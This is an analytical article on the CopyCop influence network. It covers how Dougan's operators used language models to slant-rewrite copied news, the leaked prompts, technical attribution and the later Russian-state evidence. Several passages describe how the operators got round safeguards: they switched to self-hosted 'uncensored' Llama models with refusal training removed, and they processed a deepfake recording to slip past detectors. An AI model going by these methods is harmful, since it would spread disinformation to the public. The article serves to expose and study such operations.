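# CopyCop: Recorded Future's 2024 report on a Russian fake-news network that used language models

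## What is CopyCop, and what did Recorded Future report in May 2024?

CopyCop is Recorded Future's name for a network of fake American, British and French news websites, which the security company described in a report on May 9, 2024. The operators used large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text, to rewrite articles copied from real news outlets and give them a political slant. They mixed in a much smaller number of invented stories, many of them about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Recorded Future tied the network to John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Moscow, and thought the operators probably worked from Russia and in line with the Russian government's aims.

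Recorded Future sells threat intelligence, meaning information about hackers, criminals and hostile states online. It says it has more than 1,700 businesses and government organisations as customers. Its research division, Insikt Group, wrote *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). The report's recommendations include buying Recorded Future's products. That is normal for reports of this kind, but it is a reason for some caution when a security company describes the size of a threat.

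An influence operation is an organised effort to shift opinion in another country, usually by people who hide its source. A made-up local newspaper is a good disguise for one. An analyst quoted in Tuquero's *United Facts of America* says the operator can "borrow the legitimacy of local news sites" to make a point that would otherwise draw objections. Dougan described the rest of the method in a 2016 social media post: "A fake-news site is nothing without real news." He explained that real reports with real photographs had to fill the front page so that the fake one would blend in. Sadeghi (2024) quotes the post in *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, an investigation for the news-rating company NewsGuard.

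### Dougan and DCWeekly

Dougan served in the US Marines and then, from 2005 to 2008, as a deputy in Palm Beach County, Florida. He later ran PBSOTalk, a web forum for anonymous complaints about local officials, who accused him of posting the home addresses of 14,000 police officers, judges and others. He denies hacking anything to get them. He also invented a Russian hacker, BadVolf, to take the blame for releasing phone calls that someone had recorded illegally. According to Sadeghi, FBI agents realized BadVolf was an invention and raided Dougan's home in March 2016. He fled to Russia, which gave him asylum, and Florida prosecutors later charged him with wiretapping and extortion. In Moscow he narrated videos while posing as an independent American journalist. A December 2021 video described a non-existent American bioweapons laboratory in Ukraine, and Russian officials cited it when they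 explained the invasion two months later.

The European Union sanctioned Dougan in 2025. In November 2026, hackers published files from his devices. The files confirm that a Moscow think tank financed his work, according to Hock (2026) in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*. Storm-1516 is Microsoft's name for a Russian operation that spreads staged videos and invented scandals. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, used the same files and found that Dougan was short of money and furious with Russia's internet censors.

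Researchers traced all the other sites from DCWeekly. It looked like a right-leaning Washington news outlet, and its "About Us" page described a weekly paper founded more than twenty years ago. Linvill and Warren (2023) established in *Infektion's Evolution* that no such paper existed. The current version of the site went up in April 2021. By mid-November 2023 it had published over 40,000 stories, nearly all taken from other outlets, under the names of seventeen writers who do not appear to exist. The senior political correspondent, "Jessica Devlin", had the face of Judy Batalion, a real author, who told NewsGuard that she had never heard of DCWeekly.

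### Who found what first

Other researchers had found the network before Recorded Future did, although much of the coverage read as if Recorded Future had discovered it. Kyle Ehmke, a threat intelligence researcher, had pointed out on Twitter that DCWeekly was linked to Dougan. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University then published the first long study on December 15, 2023, crediting Ehmke in a footnote. Their study connected the site to Dougan through shared servers and an old registration record. It also showed that the site had been running Fox News articles through a language model since September 20, 2023, and listed twelve invented stories that had reached DCWeekly by the same route.

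Linvill and Warren call that route narrative laundering, by analogy with money laundering. Their main example begins with placement, the first appearance of the lie. On September 30, 2023, a YouTube account with no other videos posted a clip of a woman who said that she had worked at Cartier in New York, and that Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1.1 million there and got her fired. In the next stage, layering, other outlets repeat the story until its origin is hard to see. A news site in Burkina Faso ran it on October 2, sites in Ghana and Nigeria followed within hours, and more than three dozen Russian outlets then cited the Nigerian version. The last stage, integration, needs a source that the intended audience finds credible. Western newspapers were debunking the story, so DCWeekly, which posed as one, filled that role when it ran the story on October 3. The Italian news site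 Open found that the woman was a student and salon manager in St Petersburg.

Later that December, the BBC journalist Mike Wendling reported on Dougan, DCWeekly and another of the twelve stories, the false claim that Zelensky had secretly bought two yachts for $75 million. The yachts had not been sold, but members of the US Congress had reacted to the rumour. Mind.ua's *Russian propaganda spread the fake that Zelenskyy had bought two yachts*, a summary of the BBC's findings, traces the rumour to Dougan's site. The dates that Linvill and Warren collected suggest that it passed through other sites first. A site called The Islander had the story on November 21, a Senegalese site on November 23, and DCWeekly on November 24.

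The New York Times reported on the Clemson team's newer findings on March 7, 2024. DCWeekly now had related sites, including the Miami Chronicle, the Chicago Chronicle and New York News Daily, whose names imitated those of defunct American papers. Citing the researchers and US officials, the Times connected the sites to remnants of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian "troll factory" accused of interfering in earlier US elections. Insikt Group found little evidence for that particular link.

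Insikt Group states in its report that Clemson researchers had originally identified the network, and it dates its own identification to early March 2024. But Recorded Future's short web summary does not mention Clemson, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Russian Network Pushes Fake Political News* presented the network as a major new discovery. Insikt Group named the network CopyCop and added breadth and technical detail. It mapped British and French sites alongside the American ones, found a server in Russia, and showed which established Russian networks were passing the stories on. It also recovered instructions that the operators had given to the language model and counted more than 19,000 articles, not including DCWeekly's.

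On March 19, 2024, seven weeks before the CopyCop report, Insikt Group published the results of a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the attacker to find out what an attacker could do. They tried language, image and speech models without extra training, to match the means a real adversary might have. They concluded in Recorded Future's *Adversarial Intelligence* (2024) that the most likely malicious uses of AI in 2024 would be targeted deepfakes and influence operations. FutureCIO's *Study warns against malicious use cases of AI in 2024* reports their estimate that AI could produce such content 100 times more cheaply than a traditional troll farm.

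Insikt Group later wrote that CopyCop was already using the idea when the exercise came out. The practice was six months old by then, and Linvill and Warren had documented it in December. The exercise described the method correctly, but it was hardly a prediction. Its hundredfold saving is an estimate, not a measurement of what CopyCop's operators spent.

### The sites

Insikt Group sorted twelve sites by the country whose press they imitated. It also counted twelve sites that sent visitor data to the operators' own copy of Matomo, an open-source program for measuring web traffic. The two groups of sites are not identical.

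| Group | Sites | In the country list | Tracked by Matomo |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | DCWeekly, Miami Chronicle, Boston Times, Chicago Crier, SanFranChron | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | London Crier, London Chronicle, British Chronicle, Great British Geopolitics | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | An imitation of the BBC's website | Yes | No |
| France and general | Infos Indépendants, ClearStory | Yes | Yes |
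| None | XposedEm, a discussion forum | No | Yes |

Eleven sites are on both lists. The BBC imitation, which was offline by the time of the report, had carried a smear against Wendling, the journalist who had written about Dougan a few weeks before. XposedEm, a forum for "exposing" American hypocrisy, appeared only in April 2024. When Insikt Group looked, it had three active accounts, one of them under Dougan's handle.

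The two lists together do not cover every site in the report. New York News Daily, which supplies some of the report's best evidence, is on neither list. Nor is the Chicago Chronicle, which Sadeghi says lasted two weeks. The number of sites was also soon out of date. By the end of May, NewsGuard had counted 167 domains that appeared to belong to the network, though 132 of them dated from a single week that month and at least 22 had no content.

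Most of the sites were very new. The operators registered or re-registered nine of the twelve in the country list between January 19 and March 29, 2024. The Miami Chronicle's domain dates from February 28, 2024, but its home page title described it as a source of Florida news "since 1937". The same article often appeared on several sites with nearly identical headlines. The Boston Times, for example, shared articles with both the Miami Chronicle and Great British Geopolitics.

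### What the sites published

Coverage of the war in Ukraine relied most openly on Russian sources. More than 300 articles on New York News Daily cited the Russian state news agencies RIA Novosti or TASS, and other pieces drew on the pro-Kremlin outlets Gazeta.ru and Izvestia. For example, the text of a Miami Chronicle article of March 16, 2024 was a translation of a Gazeta.ru item about an article in *The National Interest*, an American magazine. The headline credited the magazine with the claim that NATO's outdated weapons were failing Ukraine.

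The sites mixed general coverage of Israel and Gaza with accusations of Israeli war crimes, reports of friction between the American and Israeli governments, and polls showing that Americans and Israelis had come to view each other less favourably. Their coverage of American domestic issues favoured divisive subjects such as slavery reparations, gun control and immigration. For the 2024 election, the operators ran articles attacking Democrats and the Biden administration alongside more neutral accounts of Republican strategy.

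CopyCop covered French subjects less often. French-language articles on Infos Indépendants and English-language articles on the British and American sites attacked President Emmanuel Macron's policies from the right and warned against military escalation with Russia. One linked to a fake recruitment site for Frenchmen willing to fight in Ukraine. French officials had already connected that site to Russian influence operations. The British sites claimed that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government was "authoritarian", had "criminalized" Islam, and planned a "buffer zone" of NATO countries around Ukraine. Other British articles played up distrust between London and Washington.

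Insikt Group interprets this coverage as serving Russian aims, above all reducing Western military support for Ukraine. That is hard to dispute for the stories about Ukraine, but less clear for the rest. It isn't obvious which American readers a site would attract by supporting Republicans and also accusing Israel of war crimes. The mixture may come partly from the sources, since the operators copied from both Fox News and Al Jazeera. Insikt Group counted how often the sites mentioned each country but only gave examples of the themes, so the report doesn't establish how much of the output carried a Russian message and how much was ordinary news with slight changes in wording.

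### Rewritten articles and targeted stories

The network published two kinds of article, and claims about one kind often don't hold for the other. Nearly all of the output was rewritten articles, which a language model had translated or rephrased from reports in real outlets, usually with a slant. Most were about real events. They made the sites look like working newsrooms, as real news had done in Dougan's 2016 recipe.

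Targeted stories were few and false from the start. They attacked particular people, usually with a staged video or a forged document as proof, and Russian accounts and websites then promoted them on social media. They included the stories about the yachts and the Cartier receipt, as well as the two examples that Insikt Group followed most closely. On March 25, 2024, the Boston Times accused Zelensky's government of taking delivery of cocaine during his trip to Argentina for President Milei's inauguration, citing a supposed recording of drug traffickers on YouTube and a post on the blogging site Medium. On April 1, the London Crier claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. Portal Kombat, a Russian network of "Pravda" websites, spread both stories. Accounts linked to Doppelgänger, another Russian influence network, helped spread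 the second.

Linvill and Warren found at least twelve stories of this kind among DCWeekly's more than 40,000 articles, or about three in ten thousand. Insikt Group calls the targeted share on the newer sites "smaller" but gives no figure. It credited these stories, rather than the thousands of rewrites, with the network's growing engagement.

Insikt Group describes the targeted stories as human-produced, judging from how they read and how they were built. In a follow-up that June, Recorded Future (2024) more cautiously called them "likely human-crafted". Human-produced stories could still include AI-generated material. One false Miami Chronicle story relied on a recording of two former American officials, Victoria Nuland and James O'Brien, discussing who should replace the dead Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. People chose the target and devised the plot, as far as anyone can tell,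 but a machine generated the voices. Sadeghi sent the recording to a forensics specialist at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, who concluded that it was fabricated and had probably been processed to get past deepfake detectors.

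## How did the network use language models to rewrite the news?

Researchers had to infer how the network rewrote the news, because no outsider saw it happen. They relied on mistakes in the published articles, on image files and on the timing of the posts.

DCWeekly had been copying news for years before its operators began using a language model. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the operators copied articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. They replaced the original outlet's name with DCWeekly's and changed little else. After that date the wording was new, but many articles still had the same facts, quotations and pictures as a report published elsewhere the same day. The operators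 also switched sources, largely to Fox News and Russian state media. A model could translate the Russian articles and add a slant, so the operators no longer needed sources that already had the slant they wanted.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times what it had been in its busier months before the change. Wack and colleagues left out the two months just before the change, when output had slumped, so that the comparison wouldn't exaggerate the effect. They can't rule out that something else changed at the same time. Their measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though they describe it as almost double. Guns and crime came up more often, even after they allowed for the coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

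### From a real article to a fake one

A model also helped the operators choose what to copy. Some DCWeekly articles still contained a score and a reason for it. A Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax agency scored 75 for importance, as did a story about a threat to police officers. Wack and colleagues presume that high-scoring articles went on the site, but they couldn't tell whether software made the choice or a person looked at the scores.

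The operators took an article and its picture, and gave the text to a language model with a prompt, or instructions, to rewrite it with a particular slant and translate it if it was in Russian or French. The new version appeared under an invented journalist's name on a site built with WordPress, a common program for running websites. Recorded Future concluded that software very likely handled part of the writing and posting, because most of the sites followed similar daily patterns, each seemed to upload automatically every 60 minutes, and obvious mistakes kept getting through.

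The Miami Chronicle's article about NATO's outdated weapons shows the whole process. In March 2024, Gazeta.ru in Moscow ran an item about an article in the American magazine *The National Interest*. The Miami Chronicle, supposedly a Florida newspaper, posted an English version the same day. At the bottom was a note from the model that the translation of the summary "has been done in a conservative tone, as requested by the user", meaning the person or program that sent the prompt. Nobody had read the article to the end before posting it.

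### The traces that gave it away

Insikt Group first noticed the use of AI through notes like that one. Several articles contained whole paragraphs that somebody had apparently copied from a chatbot, with phrases such as "an AI language model". The other clue was that image files on the Boston Times, an English-language site, had Cyrillic names, which the researchers traced to the titles of Gazeta.ru articles. They then found that when a picture came from a major news site, the text beside it almost always came from the same article.

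More than 90 articles on Great British Geopolitics included the prompt itself by mistake. It asked for a rewrite "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and in favour of working-class French people. All these articles came from La Croix, a French newspaper, or TV5Monde, a French-language broadcaster. Insikt Group concluded that the operators probably had a separate prompt for each source, suited to its language and audience. The tailoring was rough, though, since a slant meant for French workers is odd on a site for British readers interested in geopolitics.

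According to another leftover note, the text should portray Republicans, Donald Trump, Ron DeSantis, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Russia favourably, and Democrats, Joe Biden, the war in Ukraine, big corporations and drug companies unfavourably. The tone towards NATO and the US government was to be cynical. Wack and colleagues quote nearly identical notes from DCWeekly, which suggests that the operators kept reusing one instruction.

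These traces are strong evidence of what the operators asked for, but weaker evidence about the output as a whole, because researchers can read only the prompts that leaked. Those appeared in 90 articles, about half a percent of the 19,000 that Insikt Group counted. When no prompt leaked, a reader can't tell from the text alone how much slant the operators had asked for.

### Was it OpenAI's model, and did OpenAI do anything?

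Insikt Group thought it very likely that the models came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and mentioned "many additional markers" of this without listing them. The clearest public evidence is an earlier article, published on the first day of DCWeekly's new method, which ended with a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its opinions were not necessarily those of Fox News. A model's statement about its own version is unreliable, so "GPT-3" may be wrong, but the company is probably right. The New York Times' *Once a Sheriff's Deputy in Florida, Now a Source of Disinformation* (2024) also lists ChatGPT and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 among the tools Dougan used.

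OpenAI appears not to have commented publicly on CopyCop or announced that it closed Dougan's accounts. That same month, it announced in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it had disrupted five such operations in three months. The full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), has case studies of Bad Grammar, Doppelgänger, Spamouflage, the International Union of Virtual Media and Zero Zeno, but not of CopyCop.

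That spring, Dougan's sites began to have difficulty accessing Western AI systems and he needed a replacement, according to a Washington Post story based on Russian documents. Dissent (2024) reproduces the story's opening in *American creating deepfakes targeting Harris works with Russian intel, documents show*. It isn't clear which company's systems these were, or whether the cause was a closed account or a general restriction on users in Russia. OpenAI has such a restriction, and in a separate case it cut off a service that helped people in Russia get round it.

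### Do the 19,000 articles add up?

Insikt Group counted a cumulative total of 19,000 articles outside DCWeekly as of March 2024. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* mistakenly says the network published over 19,000 articles a month. The Economist's *A Russia-linked network uses AI to rewrite real news stories* (2024) correctly reports the number as the total for 11 websites by the end of March.

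The total of 19,000 articles is hard to reconcile with the hourly uploads. A site that posts one article an hour produces about 720 a month, so reaching that total would take about 26 months of publishing, combined across all the sites. Most of the sites were only weeks old. The table is based on the registration dates in the report's appendix and treats each site as posting without a break from its first day.

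| Site | Registered or re-registered (2024) | Days to March 31 | Articles at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Times | January 19 | 72 | 1,728 |
| Infos Indépendants | January 27 | 64 | 1,536 |
| Great British Geopolitics | February 21 | 39 | 936 |
| London Chronicle | February 21 | 39 | 936 |
| British Chronicle | February 22 | 38 | 912 |
| Miami Chronicle | February 28 | 32 | 768 |
| SanFranChron | March 19 | 12 | 288 |
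| Chicago Crier | March 20 | 11 | 264 |
| London Crier | March 25 | 6 | 144 |
| **Total** | | **313** | **7,512** |

That leaves about 11,500 articles unexplained. The appendix gives no registration date for ClearStory and doesn't list New York News Daily. To publish the rest at one article an hour each, those two sites would have had to run continuously since early August 2023, before even DCWeekly used a language model. One sentence in the report dates three of the British sites to February 2023, in which case they would have published far more than the missing articles, but the appendix gives 2024, and the earlier year looks like a mistake.

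More likely, an hourly upload could contain several articles. Spread over the 313 days in the table, 19,000 articles come to about 61 per site per day, or two or three an hour. DCWeekly had averaged about 94 a day between April and November 2023, so the total is believable for Dougan's sites, but one article an hour can't be the normal rate. Insikt Group doesn't give a count for each site or the date of the first article, either of which would have settled the question.

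### What changed after the exposure

The operators responded to Recorded Future's May 9, 2024 report by registering new domains. Between May 10 and May 12, they registered nearly all of the 120 that Recorded Future's Insikt Group describes in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). The New York Times counted 103 new sites in two days. The names came in alliterative series, such as Policy Paddock, Policy Patch and Policy Porch. Most of the sites focused on the American election, and their articles mentioned Trump about 47 times as often as Macron. The old French site and several of the British ones went offline.

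Some of the changes made the network harder to trace. The operators moved most of the new sites from Russian servers to rented ones in the United States, although one British-themed site stayed on the Russian server that Insikt Group had already named. They also left out Matomo, the visitor counter that had helped the researchers find the original network, so they no longer had detailed visitor numbers for the new sites.

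CopyCop kept reusing picture files, which is how Insikt Group found many of the new sites. On May 16, 2024, The Epoch Times, a right-wing American newspaper, published a story about Senator John Cornyn's warning of a terrorist threat at the southern border. By the next day, two CopyCop sites, Flyover Beacon and the Harrisburg Chronicle, had each run their own version. The headlines and text differed, so a search for copied sentences would have missed the connection. But both sites had uploaded the picture under the same filename, which contained The Epoch Times's original headline.

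The Epoch Times was typical of the new sources, which also included Breitbart, the New York Post and Zero Hedge, a financial blog with a record of false stories. In 2023 a language model had let DCWeekly expand from partisan outlets to more mainstream ones. The American sites now went back to partisan outlets, whose articles already had much of the slant.

The network also invented more journalists. Insikt Group collected 1,041 of them from the WordPress user lists of the new sites. Nearly every site that had any fake journalists had exactly ten, and four had twenty, so only about a hundred of the 120 sites seem to have had any. The biographies repeated phrases such as "is an accomplished journalist", a sign that a model had written them too.

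Fewer leftover prompts appeared in the articles, which Insikt Group interpreted as an attempt to hide the use of AI. But more than 250 headlines on 58 sites began with "Special Report" and a two-digit number. The numbers were meaningless, since articles about the same delayed launch of NASA's Starliner spacecraft had different ones. Insikt Group concluded that they were probably also left over from a language model.

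### The move to self-hosted models

In Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Insikt Group counted at least 200 new sites by September 2025, 141 of them posing as French news outlets. Another 94 sites that had targeted the German election brought the year's total to roughly 300. The network had also begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili. The operators kept many sites stocked with rewritten news until the sites were needed. Of 35 new American sites, only six had carried one of the network's own invented stories or appeared on social media.

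*Inside the CopyCop Playbook*, a post on Recorded Future's website, says the network produces thousands of fake stories a day. Three hundred sites could produce that many by publishing ten each per day. Most of the stories would be rewrites of real reports, so "fake" describes them only loosely.

The operators had also come to rely less on Western AI companies, or not at all. Insikt Group thinks they very likely used their own servers to run altered versions of Llama 3, a family of models that Meta had released for anyone to download. These versions are "uncensored", meaning that someone has removed the training that makes a model refuse certain requests.

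Much of the evidence comes from Dougan. At a round table in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased against Russian news. He mentioned an uncensored version of Llama and said he had asked the news agency TASS for articles to train models on. In a French television interview that June, he claimed to run his own models, and the footage showed a script on his screen that called a program for running them. Insikt Group also found a login page for self-hosted chat software on a domain linked to him.

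Another clue came from a February 2025 article on a site called Bayou City, which included a note from the model that its knowledge ended in January 2023. Insikt Group's best match has a knowledge cutoff of March 2023, but the researchers point out that models often report this date incorrectly. They named two candidates, apparently because these were the most popular uncensored versions, and they waver between Llama 3 and the later Llama 3.1. There is good evidence that the network used some form of Llama, but the exact version is a guess.

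Removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and Insikt Group thinks this is why the model's notes were appearing in articles again. In one article, the model asked for clarification because the text it had received seemed to mix different topics. It also hadn't used the structured format that would have let software separate the article from any comments.

One of these notes suggests that the machine-written rewrites and the human-made targeted stories sometimes overlapped. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News ran an "exclusive" about a huge Russian attack supposedly planned against Ukraine, citing leaked NATO intelligence. The article ended with a note from the model describing the tone as "objective and factual". People may well have invented the story, but a model had evidently rewritten it.

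The most direct evidence of automation comes from files hacked from Dougan's devices. Bernhard (2026), in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront*, reports for the German outlet CORRECTIV that the files include a simulation of a program Dougan developed to spread disinformation articles in bulk using AI. Bernhard calls the program the heart of the campaign. In 2024, Insikt Group could only infer that such a program existed from the hourly posts and careless mistakes. However, the simulation does not show what the program published, and CORRECTIV's source said the files were incomplete.

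### Can AI companies still stop it?

An AI company can close an account when it discovers that the user is running an influence operation, but this doesn't work against a self-hosted model. Once somebody has downloaded Llama, Meta has no account to close and can't see the prompts.

Closing accounts has limits even where a company has control. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a Russian operation that was using the company's models again a year after OpenAI first wrote about it, and that made videos with other companies' tools. Rewriting is also hard to recognise as abuse, because a student or an editor might ask for the same article in a more conservative tone. Recorded Future similarly noted that most providers' rules allow other tasks that could help such a network, such as thinking up domain names or improving a site's search ranking.

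Losing access probably did set the operators back. They needed servers, which Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for, and their new models made more mistakes. But the network kept growing, so the setback was evidently manageable. Rewriting a news story is easy for a language model, and a small one does it well enough for articles that mainly have to fill a front page. Account closures may do more against operations that want a better model or don't want to run their own. OpenAI has since disrupted one such Russian operation, which used ChatGPT to promote an invented think tank and its "sovereignty index".

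Other companies still have some control over a network like CopyCop, because its sites need domain names and hosting. In 2025, most of the new American sites used Cloudflare, a service that can hide where a site is hosted, and Insikt Group was almost certain that they ran on a server owned by the American company Akamai. But the operators seem to have prepared for takedowns. From March 2025, they kept copies of some French sites at the addresses of other sites in the network, so that a story could stay online after its original site went offline.

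## What ties the network to John Mark Dougan and the Russian state?

In May 2024, Recorded Future had strong evidence that one operator controlled the CopyCop sites and good evidence that the operator was Dougan. Its evidence that the Russian state was behind him was much weaker. Better evidence about the state's role came later, from leaked documents, government investigations and a hack.

### Did one operator control the sites?

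A TLS certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the right site and encrypt the connection. One certificate can cover several addresses, and whoever requests it normally has to prove control of them all. Recorded Future found three certificates that each covered three addresses. One covered DCWeekly, ClearStory and the operators' Matomo server, which counted visitors. Another covered the Boston Times, Chicago Crier and SanFranChron, and the third covered the British Chronicle, London Chronicle and Great British Geopolitics.

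The certificates alone reveal three small groups of sites, but Matomo connected the groups. When somebody visited a site, a script reported the visit and the site's identifying number to the Matomo server. Insikt Group sent the server requests with different numbers. The server returned code 204 (success, with nothing to send back) for valid numbers and code 400 (bad request) for invalid ones. Numbers 1 to 12 were valid, so the server was probably tracking twelve sites. The researchers then matched numbers to names by examining the requests the sites sent. DCWeekly was number 1, and the XposedEm forum, the newest, was number 12.

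Anyone could copy the tracking script, but only someone with access to the Matomo server could give a site its own number. Insikt Group concluded that the same operators "almost certainly" owned the twelve sites, which also shared WordPress designs, invented journalists and hosting. Common control is a much better explanation than a freelance web administrator with several clients. Such an administrator might leave some of the same technical traces, but separate clients would be very unlikely to publish nearly identical articles under invented names.

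### Was it Dougan?

Linvill and Warren had already connected DCWeekly to Dougan, and whoever ran DCWeekly evidently had access to the server that tracked the other sites.

Most of the sites used Cloudflare, which hides a site's real server, but Insikt Group found the server behind the British Chronicle on a Moscow telephone company's network. Its page title was "The Boston Times", and it had previously used the address of the fake BBC site. In April 2024 it also hosted XposedEm, a site where one of the three active accounts was BadVolf. That account is stronger evidence than the server's location, because anyone can rent a server in Moscow and BadVolf was a Russian hacker Dougan had invented in Florida. When the New York Times interviewed him for *Once a sheriff's deputy in Florida*, he confirmed in writing that he had posed as BadVolf.

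Around March 31, 2024, another address on the same domain as the Matomo server began sending visitors to a video site called Video Vista. The site had pirated films, Russian-language material and videos from Dougan's YouTube channel. Insikt Group thinks an account named "Masha" probably belonged to Dougan's translator. Somebody else could have used his alias and reposted his videos, but would have had little reason to do so on a forum with three accounts.

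The smear of Mike Wendling on the fake BBC page, which was online by January 13, 2024, suggests a personal motive. Wendling had just written about Dougan, who therefore had a more obvious reason to single him out than a Russian agency that might want to discredit a BBC reporter. Dougan had also used fake websites against former employers before. NewsGuard was another target. According to Sadeghi, six months before a NewsGuard analyst came across Dougan's Washington site, Dougan was behind a YouTube video that threatened the company's co-chief executive and showed an aerial picture of the executive's home. Recorded Future later found that CopyCop's operators registered a site called "News Guard Parody" in March 2025, after NewsGuard had written about Dougan and his network.

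The most direct evidence came from Dougan. Two days after the New York Times wrote about the new sites in March 2024, he published a rebuttal on DCWeekly. He said he owned the new domains but denied they were part of a Russian influence operation.

### What did the 2024 report conclude about the Russian state?

Insikt Group was more confident that the operators were in Russia than that the government was helping them. The report's wording differed between its summary and its attribution section.

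| Claim | Summary | Attribution section |
|---|---|---|
| Someone operated the network from Russia | "likely" | "very likely" |
| The network was aligned with the Russian government | "likely" | No separate qualifier |
| The network received strategy, support or oversight from Russian government entities | Not mentioned | "realistic possibility" |

A network can operate from Russia and share the Russian state's aims without working for it. The more important claim is that the state supported or oversaw the network, which Recorded Future described only as a possibility.

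Recorded Future linked CopyCop to the Russian state largely by looking at who promoted its stories. Portal Kombat and accounts linked to Doppelgänger spread CopyCop's targeted stories. The Russian foreign ministry's journal *International Affairs* picked up the cocaine story, and the Russian embassy in South Africa shared the Highgrove House story.

CopyCop promoted the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a front organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin had financed. Prigozhin had also owned the Internet Research Agency, the old troll factory, and Insikt Group found no other sign of a connection between it and CopyCop. CopyCop also promoted InfoRos, a fake news agency. Insikt Group thinks Unit 54777 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, very likely runs InfoRos.

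None of this proves that anyone in the government directed the network. Russian embassies and propaganda sites share what is useful to them, whoever wrote it. American politicians also repeated the yacht story, which doesn't imply that they wrote or ordered it. CopyCop's use of material from InfoRos doesn't prove that InfoRos controlled it either, since CopyCop also copied articles from Fox News and La Croix, which plainly didn't control it.

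Matching narratives are also weak evidence of state direction, because an American who had fled to Moscow and supported Russia's war would probably attack Zelensky and NATO without instructions. Proving direction would require evidence such as orders or payments, and Insikt Group presented neither in May 2024. "Realistic possibility" now looks too cautious, but it was a reasonable description of the evidence at the time.

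Insikt Group was less careful elsewhere in the report, where it wrote that Dougan had operated in the Russian government's interests since at least 2016, the year he fled. In the later documents, his work with the think tank that financed him goes back only to 2021.

### The Washington Post's documents

In October 2024, the Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had shown it, most covering March 2021 to August 2024. The article describes frequent meetings between Dougan and two leaders of the Center for Geopolitical Expertise (CGE), a Moscow think tank founded by the far-right ideologue Alexander Dugin: its head, Valery Korovin, and its deputy director, Yury Khoroshenky. Khoroshenky, who used the name Khoroshevsky, had been sending money directly to Dougan's bank account since April 2022. Two European security officials told the Post that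 Khoroshenky was an officer in GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political interference.

In June 2019, before he began working with Dougan, Korovin wrote to the Russian defence ministry proposing "an internet war against the U.S. on its territory". In March 2021 he described himself and Dougan as "one team". When Dougan offered to train Russian troops early in the invasion of Ukraine, Korovin told him he would be more useful promoting his false story about American bioweapons laboratories.

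Khoroshenky also gave instructions. He once wanted Dougan and other foreign journalists in Moscow to report "within one hour" that Russian troops had killed foreign mercenaries, and promised bonuses. But Dougan also took the initiative, which seems more like the behavior of a contractor than of an agent waiting for orders. In 2024, he pressed Korovin for money for a server that could generate its own AI content.

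Dougan also told Korovin that he was using AI to translate Russian articles for DCWeekly and make them critical of NATO and the US government. This closely matches the leaked prompts. But Recorded Future had published some of those prompts five months before the Post's article, so the match doesn't prove that the documents are genuine. The intelligence service had also shared the documents to show how far Russian interference went, and it had little reason to include anything that weakened the case.

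### What governments concluded

The U.S. Treasury imposed sanctions on the CGE and Korovin on December 31, 2024. It accused the CGE of directing and subsidising deepfakes and disinformation about candidates in that year's American election. It also said a GRU officer connected to the CGE had directed Korovin and other staff. This is a much stronger claim than alignment, but it may not be independent of the Post's reporting. The Treasury describes the GRU unit's work in almost the same words as the newspaper, so both may have relied on the same intelligence.

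In May 2025, VIGINUM, the agency within France's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) that monitors foreign digital interference, published a study of Storm-1516. The researchers thought the operation mainly aimed to discredit Ukraine's government, probably in the hope of stopping Western aid. The operation also targeted European leaders, especially around elections. These aims resemble those Insikt Group had found on the CopyCop sites, but aims alone can't establish who gave the orders.

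The EU sanctioned Dougan on December 15, 2025, on the grounds that he received Russian support and instructions for influencing elections. The German government attributed Storm-1516 to Russia the same month, after analyses by its domestic and foreign intelligence services, and summoned the Russian ambassador. It also connected the campaign to the CGE, according to Faktenfackel's *CORRECTIV* (2026), a German summary of CORRECTIV's reporting. The US, the EU and Germany reached similar conclusions, but they may share intelligence, so their agreement shouldn't count as three separate confirmations.

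### The November 2026 leak

On November 10, 2026, hackers published files from Dougan's devices. The hackers support Ukraine and call themselves BORSCHT, according to Raw Story's *'Now we have the receipts'* (2026). CORRECTIV and The Insider had seen the files before publication.

Hock found that Khoroshevsky had regularly sent Dougan proofs of payment for running his fake websites in 2022 and 2023. On August 24, 2022, for example, Khoroshevsky announced a transfer and soon afterwards sent a receipt for 108,000 roubles (less than €2,000 at the time) "for August and the equipment", Faktenfackel reports. He also gave Dougan small instructions. In May 2022, he asked him to post two links on his Telegram channel, both to stories about supposed American-backed laboratories in Ukraine and Georgia. Lyndell found that Dougan did so immediately.

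The files also strengthen the case that Dougan ran the sites. They include the publishing program he used, which Raw Story says had produced more than 20,000 articles on 45 fake news sites. A slide from his November 2024 presentation puts the number of sites launched that May at 181. NewsGuard had counted 167 by the end of that month, so outside researchers had evidently found most of them.

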